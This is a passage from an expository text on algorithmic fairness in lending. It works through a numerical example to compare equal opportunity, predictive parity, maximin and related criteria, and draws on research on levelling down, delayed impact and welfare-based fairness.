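A bank's best rule under equal opportunity or predictive parity makes one expected utility equal in both groups, but that doesn't show whether anyone is better off. To find out, the bank can compare each group's average utility before and after adopting the rule, both among the people the criterion covers and among all applicants.

The table shows who gains and who loses under each rule in the lending example, where a repaid loan is worth 10 to the applicant, a default −5 and a refusal 0.

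| | Single threshold | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among would-be repayers | 9.13 in A, 7.06 in B | 7.06 in both | 9.13 in A, 4.94 in B |
| Average among approved applicants | 6.81 in A, 5.80 in B | 8.01 in A, 5.80 in B | 6.81 in both |
| Average among all applicants | 5.45 in A, 2.90 in B | 4.50 in A, 2.90 in B | 5.45 in A, 2.18 in B |
| Bank's profit | 68 | 63.2 | 64.4 |

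Each criterion eliminates the gap it targets and roughly doubles the other. Under equal opportunity, the gap between the two groups' approved applicants grows from 1.01 to 2.2, because nearly all of A's remaining borrowers have a score of 0.9. Under predictive parity, the gap between the groups' would-be repayers grows from 2.07 to 4.19, because the bank refuses 18 more people in B, about 11 of whom would have repaid.

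Neither criterion makes B better off. Under equal opportunity, A gets about 24 fewer loans and B gets no more. Under predictive parity, B gets 18 fewer loans and loses a quarter of its average utility.

Under predictive parity, the average among B's approved applicants rises from 5.80 to 6.81 only because 18 people with weaker prospects are no longer approved. The 32 people who still get loans have the same prospects as before, so no borrower has gained anything.

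### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the "levelling down" objection to egalitarianism. As Weerts and colleagues explain it, one can reach equality by lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off, which doesn't benefit the worse-off in absolute terms. The equal-opportunity rule in the table lowers group A in this way. Predictive parity also levels down, but more strangely, because the group that loses was already worse off.

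According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, the egalitarians G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin both defend equality as the best account of what justice is, even where it requires levelling down, and leave the compromise with other values for later. On that view, A's loss under equal opportunity at least achieves something, because the gap between the groups' overall averages narrows from 2.55 to 1.60. Predictive parity is harder to defend this way because it widens the gap to 3.27.

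The levelling down happens mainly because the bank and its applicants want the same decisions at all three scores in the example. The single threshold therefore gives a loan to every applicant who can expect to gain from one, and to no one else. The two groups' averages under this threshold are 5.45 and 2.90, and no rule could raise either average, so any departure from the threshold leaves at least one group worse off.

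Suppose instead that B's 50 lowest scorers had a score of 0.45. A loan to one of them would cost the bank 0.1 on average and be worth 1.75 to the borrower. The bank would then lose less by raising B's TPR than by lowering A's. Under equal opportunity, it would make about 39 more loans in B, raising B's average from 2.90 to 3.58, while A's would stay at 5.45. So equal opportunity can help a disadvantaged group when the bank turns away people who would benefit from a loan. Banks probably do this often, since lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan.

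Predictive parity would still reduce B's average to 2.18 in this version. It leads a bank to lend more to B only if B's borrowers have been repaying more often than A's, which might happen if the bank has been holding B to a stricter standard.

### When the disadvantaged group is small

The outcome also depends on how many people are in each group. If B has only 25 applicants, with the same mix of scores, the cheapest way for the bank to satisfy equal opportunity is to lend to more people in B instead of refusing people in A. (Fractions of people are again averages.)

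The bank then approves about 8.8 of the 12.5 applicants in B who score 0.3, and B's TPR rises to A's 0.913. Average utility rises from 7.06 to 9.13 among B's would-be repayers and falls from −1.43 to −3.94 among its would-be defaulters. B's overall average falls from 2.90 to about 2.72, because each new borrower's chance of repaying is below the applicants' break-even point of one third, giving an expected loss of 0.5.

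If the bank looked only at the utility that equal opportunity equalises, it would see a large improvement for B and no change for A. The losses fall on B's defaulters, whom the criterion leaves out.

Group size matters for predictive parity too. If B had twice as many applicants as A, the bank would lower A's PPV instead of raising B's. A's average would then fall slightly, to 5.39, and B's would stay at 2.90.

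### Delayed effects on credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of harm in a more general model, where a borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. It examines how a lending rule changes a group's average score. As a bank approves more of a group's applicants, starting with the highest scorers, the average change in score rises to a peak and then falls, possibly below zero. B's average utility in the lending example follows a similar curve, peaking at 2.90 when the bank approves 50 of 100 applicants and falling to 2.65 when it approves everyone.

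Liu and colleagues say a rule causes active harm if it lowers a group's average score, and relative harm if the group does worse than it would under the bank's most profitable rule. Equal opportunity causes relative harm to the small group B.

The assumption here is that any loan the bank wants to make also benefits the borrower on average, because the bank requires a higher chance of repayment than the borrower needs to benefit. The most profitable rule then never causes active harm. Equal opportunity can cause active harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and matching the other group's TPR would take more loans than the disadvantaged group can benefit from.

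Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend too little. Suppose a third group had 30 applicants with a score of 0.9 and 70 with a score of 0. The bank would approve only 30% of them, compared with 80% of group A, but those 30 would include every repayer, so the group's TPR would be 1. The cheapest way for the bank to match A's TPR of 0.913 would be to refuse two or three of the 30 good applicants. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

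They then ran simulations on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used, comparing white and Black borrowers. They assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a score and a default removes 150, so a borrower gains on average only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect was close to that of the most profitable rule. If a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered the average.

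Equal opportunity can cause active harm in theory, but it didn't in these simulations. That result depends on the assumed point changes and covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues also point out that a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends that group too little to begin with, which leaves more room for a fairness criterion to help.

### Welfare by group, and later research

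Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the positive decision. They studied a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary, and proved that tightening a limit on the disparity between groups can lower this share in both groups at once. They illustrated the result on a dataset of US incomes. A regulator who always preferred the "fairer" classifier would therefore violate the Pareto principle, which rules out choosing an option that leaves everybody worse off than an available alternative.

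As a convenient substitute for the usual criteria, the constraint in these proofs limits how strongly group membership correlates with distance from the boundary, rather than fixing TPR directly. The welfare measure also counts every approval as a benefit. In the case with 25 applicants in B, the group's approval rate rises from 50% to 85%. Hu and Chen would count this as a gain for B, even though the average applicant in B loses.

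The review *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes an emerging line of work that judges fairness by welfare. Research on repeated decisions also grew. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), its central finding is that imposing a fairness criterion in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

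Valdrighi and colleagues ask instead when a fairer rule is also better for the bank. Suppose the bank just breaks even on an applicant with a score of 0.5, and that repaying would raise the score to 0.6 while defaulting would lower it to 0.4. If the bank approves this applicant, there is an even chance that they return as a customer worth 0.2 to the bank. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. If the bank refuses them now, they return with the same score and are still worth nothing to it. The bank therefore gains in the long run by also approving applicants slightly below the break-even score.

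This argument works best when fairness means improving outcomes for the worst-off group, because the bank then never has to approve fewer people in any group. If fairness means equality, the bank may also refuse more people in the better-off group, and its gain on one group has to outweigh its loss on the other.

The bank can gain even when borrowers don't. If it measures success by predictive accuracy, it can benefit from defaults, because a borrower whose probability of repaying falls from 0.5 to 0.1 is much easier to classify.

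### Aims other than equality

If both criteria fail the check, the bank can equalise the groups' overall average utilities, or adopt a pattern of justice other than equality. Baumann and colleagues describe three. Maximin makes the worst-off group's utility as high as possible. Prioritarianism maximises a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, with more weight on the worst-off group. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum utility.

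In the original example, the single threshold already gives B the highest average any rule can, 2.90, so none of these aims can raise it. To do better for B, the bank would have to change the loans themselves. If it treated defaulters more gently, so that a default was worth −2 instead of −5, B's average would rise to 3.32 with the same approvals.

The patterns give more interesting results when B's 50 lowest-scoring applicants score 0.45. The table shows the most profitable rule under each aim, using averages over all applicants except in the equal-opportunity row.

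| Aim | Average in A | Average in B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only (single threshold) | 5.45 | 2.90 | 68.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 5.45 | 3.58 | 64.1 |
| At least 3.5 in each group | 5.45 | 3.50 | 64.6 |
| Maximin | 5.45 | 3.78 | 63.0 |
| Equal averages | 3.78 | 3.78 | 52.5 |

The bank approves everyone in B under both maximin and equal averages, so nobody in B is better off under equal averages. To make the averages equal, the bank must also refuse 30 people in A scored 0.6 and five or six scored 0.9. This lowers A's average utility by 1.67 and the bank's profit by another 10.5.

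Prioritarianism would require the same rule as maximin here, because helping B takes nothing from A. The two differ when loans are scarce. Suppose the bank can make only 60 loans, and gives them to 40 people in A and 20 in B, all with scores of 0.9. Moving one loan from A to somebody in B with a score of 0.6 would lower A's utility by 8.5 and raise B's by 4. Maximin would require the move, since B is worse off. Prioritarianism would require it only if B's utility counted more than about 2.1 times as much as A's.

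The result also depends on whose utility the bank averages. If it applied maximin only to would-be repayers, it would have to approve every applicant, however likely they were to default. If it applied maximin only to approved applicants, it would reject everyone scored below 0.9. Each criterion ignores some applicants, and replacing equality with maximin doesn't fix that problem and may make it worse.

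### The cancer drug and the worst-off group

Baumann and colleagues argue for maximin with the example of the cancer drug described earlier, which cures everyone but leaves some patients with serious side effects. The hospital treats patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Because the clinical trials didn't represent the minority group properly, its members are more likely to suffer side effects, and the hospital treats fewer of them.

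Under maximin, the hospital has no reason to equalise treatment rates, although equal rates may seem fair because a risk of side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a cure. To equalise them, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is below 50%. For a patient with a 40% chance, the expected loss is 0.48 years of healthy life with treatment and 0.40 without it. The hospital might also turn away majority patients who would benefit, which would leave both groups worse off.

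The example depends on Baumann and colleagues' assumption that the hospital's threshold, which it sets because of costs, happens to be the point at which patients break even. If the hospital treated only patients with a chance above 70%, some minority patients would miss out on a drug that would help them, and both maximin and equal treatment rates could improve their position.

They also suggest combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would get without any fairness requirement. This would rule out levelling down. In the original lending example, only the single threshold keeps both groups at their baselines, so the bank would have to accept the remaining inequality.

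### What maximin and equality cost on credit data

Gupta and colleagues compared the two aims on a German credit dataset. They calculated the best available combinations of lender's utility and fairness, so that the people concerned could see the options before choosing one. When fairness meant raising the worst-off group's utility, which they call Rawlsian, rules with separate thresholds for each group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. When it meant equal utility, removing all inequality left the lender with less than 75% of that maximum.

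These percentages come from illustrative utility weights, and they measure the loss of utility from achieving two different aims. A lender that keeps 98% of its utility may still leave a wide gap between the groups. Rules with the same threshold for both groups could not get close to equality without a large loss, so how much it matters whether separate thresholds are lawful also depends on the aim.

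Gupta and colleagues also tested randomised rules, under which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Choosing between two rules at random gives each group the average of what it would get under them, which can allow compromises that no fixed threshold does. If the aim is equality, their theory predicts that randomising helps when the decision maker gains much more from a correct approval than it loses from a mistaken one. If the aim is to help the worst-off group, randomising helps only if the decision maker's interests also conflict with those of at least one group.

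Among rules that treat the groups separately, the best randomised rules covered 96% of the range between the worst and best combinations of profit and equality on the German test data, compared with 63% for fixed thresholds. Randomising brought no such gain under the Rawlsian aim. Randomised rules are harder to justify to an applicant who loses the draw, and Gupta and colleagues suggest limiting them to cases where the outcome is most uncertain.

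### Group averages and individual people

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, a later paper by three of the four researchers who developed the Baumann et al. framework, argues that such comparisons are easy to misread. Theories of justice such as egalitarianism and maximin usually concern individuals, whereas fairness metrics compare groups. No real system gives every individual exactly what the theory recommends. On their account, a group metric tests whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on one group, but not whether the overall distribution is close to just. They call this view approximate justice.

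In one of their examples, a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin. Applied to the lending example, this rule would give would-be repayers in both groups an expected utility of 5, so equal opportunity would hold. But only half the people with an equal claim to a loan would get one. Conversely, if a teacher marks down every student in a very small group, grades across the whole class may still look nearly equal, and only a comparison between groups would reveal the bias.

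Each theory therefore needs its own test. For sufficientarianism, one suggested test is whether the same share of each group reaches the minimum. For maximin, one option is to check whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of individuals.

In the lending example, the worst-off individuals are borrowers who default. Under the single threshold, 17% of A's applicants and 14% of B's default. Under equal opportunity the figures are 7% and 14%, and under predictive parity they are 17% and 7%. The single threshold therefore spreads defaults most evenly between the groups, while equal opportunity and predictive parity each make one group's applicants about twice as likely to default as the other's.

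### Reasons to keep the simpler criteria

All these checks require utility weights, whereas TPR and PPV can be calculated without them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute the weights or estimate them badly, and recommend involving those affected and testing other weights.

A small change in the value assigned to a default can reverse the result. If a default were worth −4 to the borrower instead of −5, an applicant scored 0.3 would expect to gain from a loan. Equal opportunity would then raise the average utility in the 25-person group B from 3.04 to 3.11, instead of lowering it from 2.90 to 2.72. A bank could pick the weight that supported the conclusion it wanted, and an auditor would struggle to prove that weight wrong. By contrast, an auditor can recalculate a PPV from the bank's loan records alone.

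Other conclusions are much less sensitive. In the main example, predictive parity lowers B's average as long as applicants scored 0.6 can expect to gain from a loan. They can, unless a default harms them more than 1.5 times as much as a repaid loan helps them.

Group totals can also be easier to measure than TPR. If a refusal is worth the same to everyone, the bank can calculate the totals from its selection rates and its borrowers' outcomes. This advantage disappears if refusal does more harm to applicants who would have repaid than to others.

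Equal opportunity and predictive parity can be measured without being imposed as constraints. Weerts and colleagues distinguish measuring a fairness metric from forcing a model to satisfy it, and argue that forcing a model to satisfy a metric often fails to produce the fair distribution that made the metric attractive. A regulator could require banks to report TPR and PPV for each group, investigate large gaps, and ask for each group's total utility under several sets of weights before ordering a bank to close the gaps.
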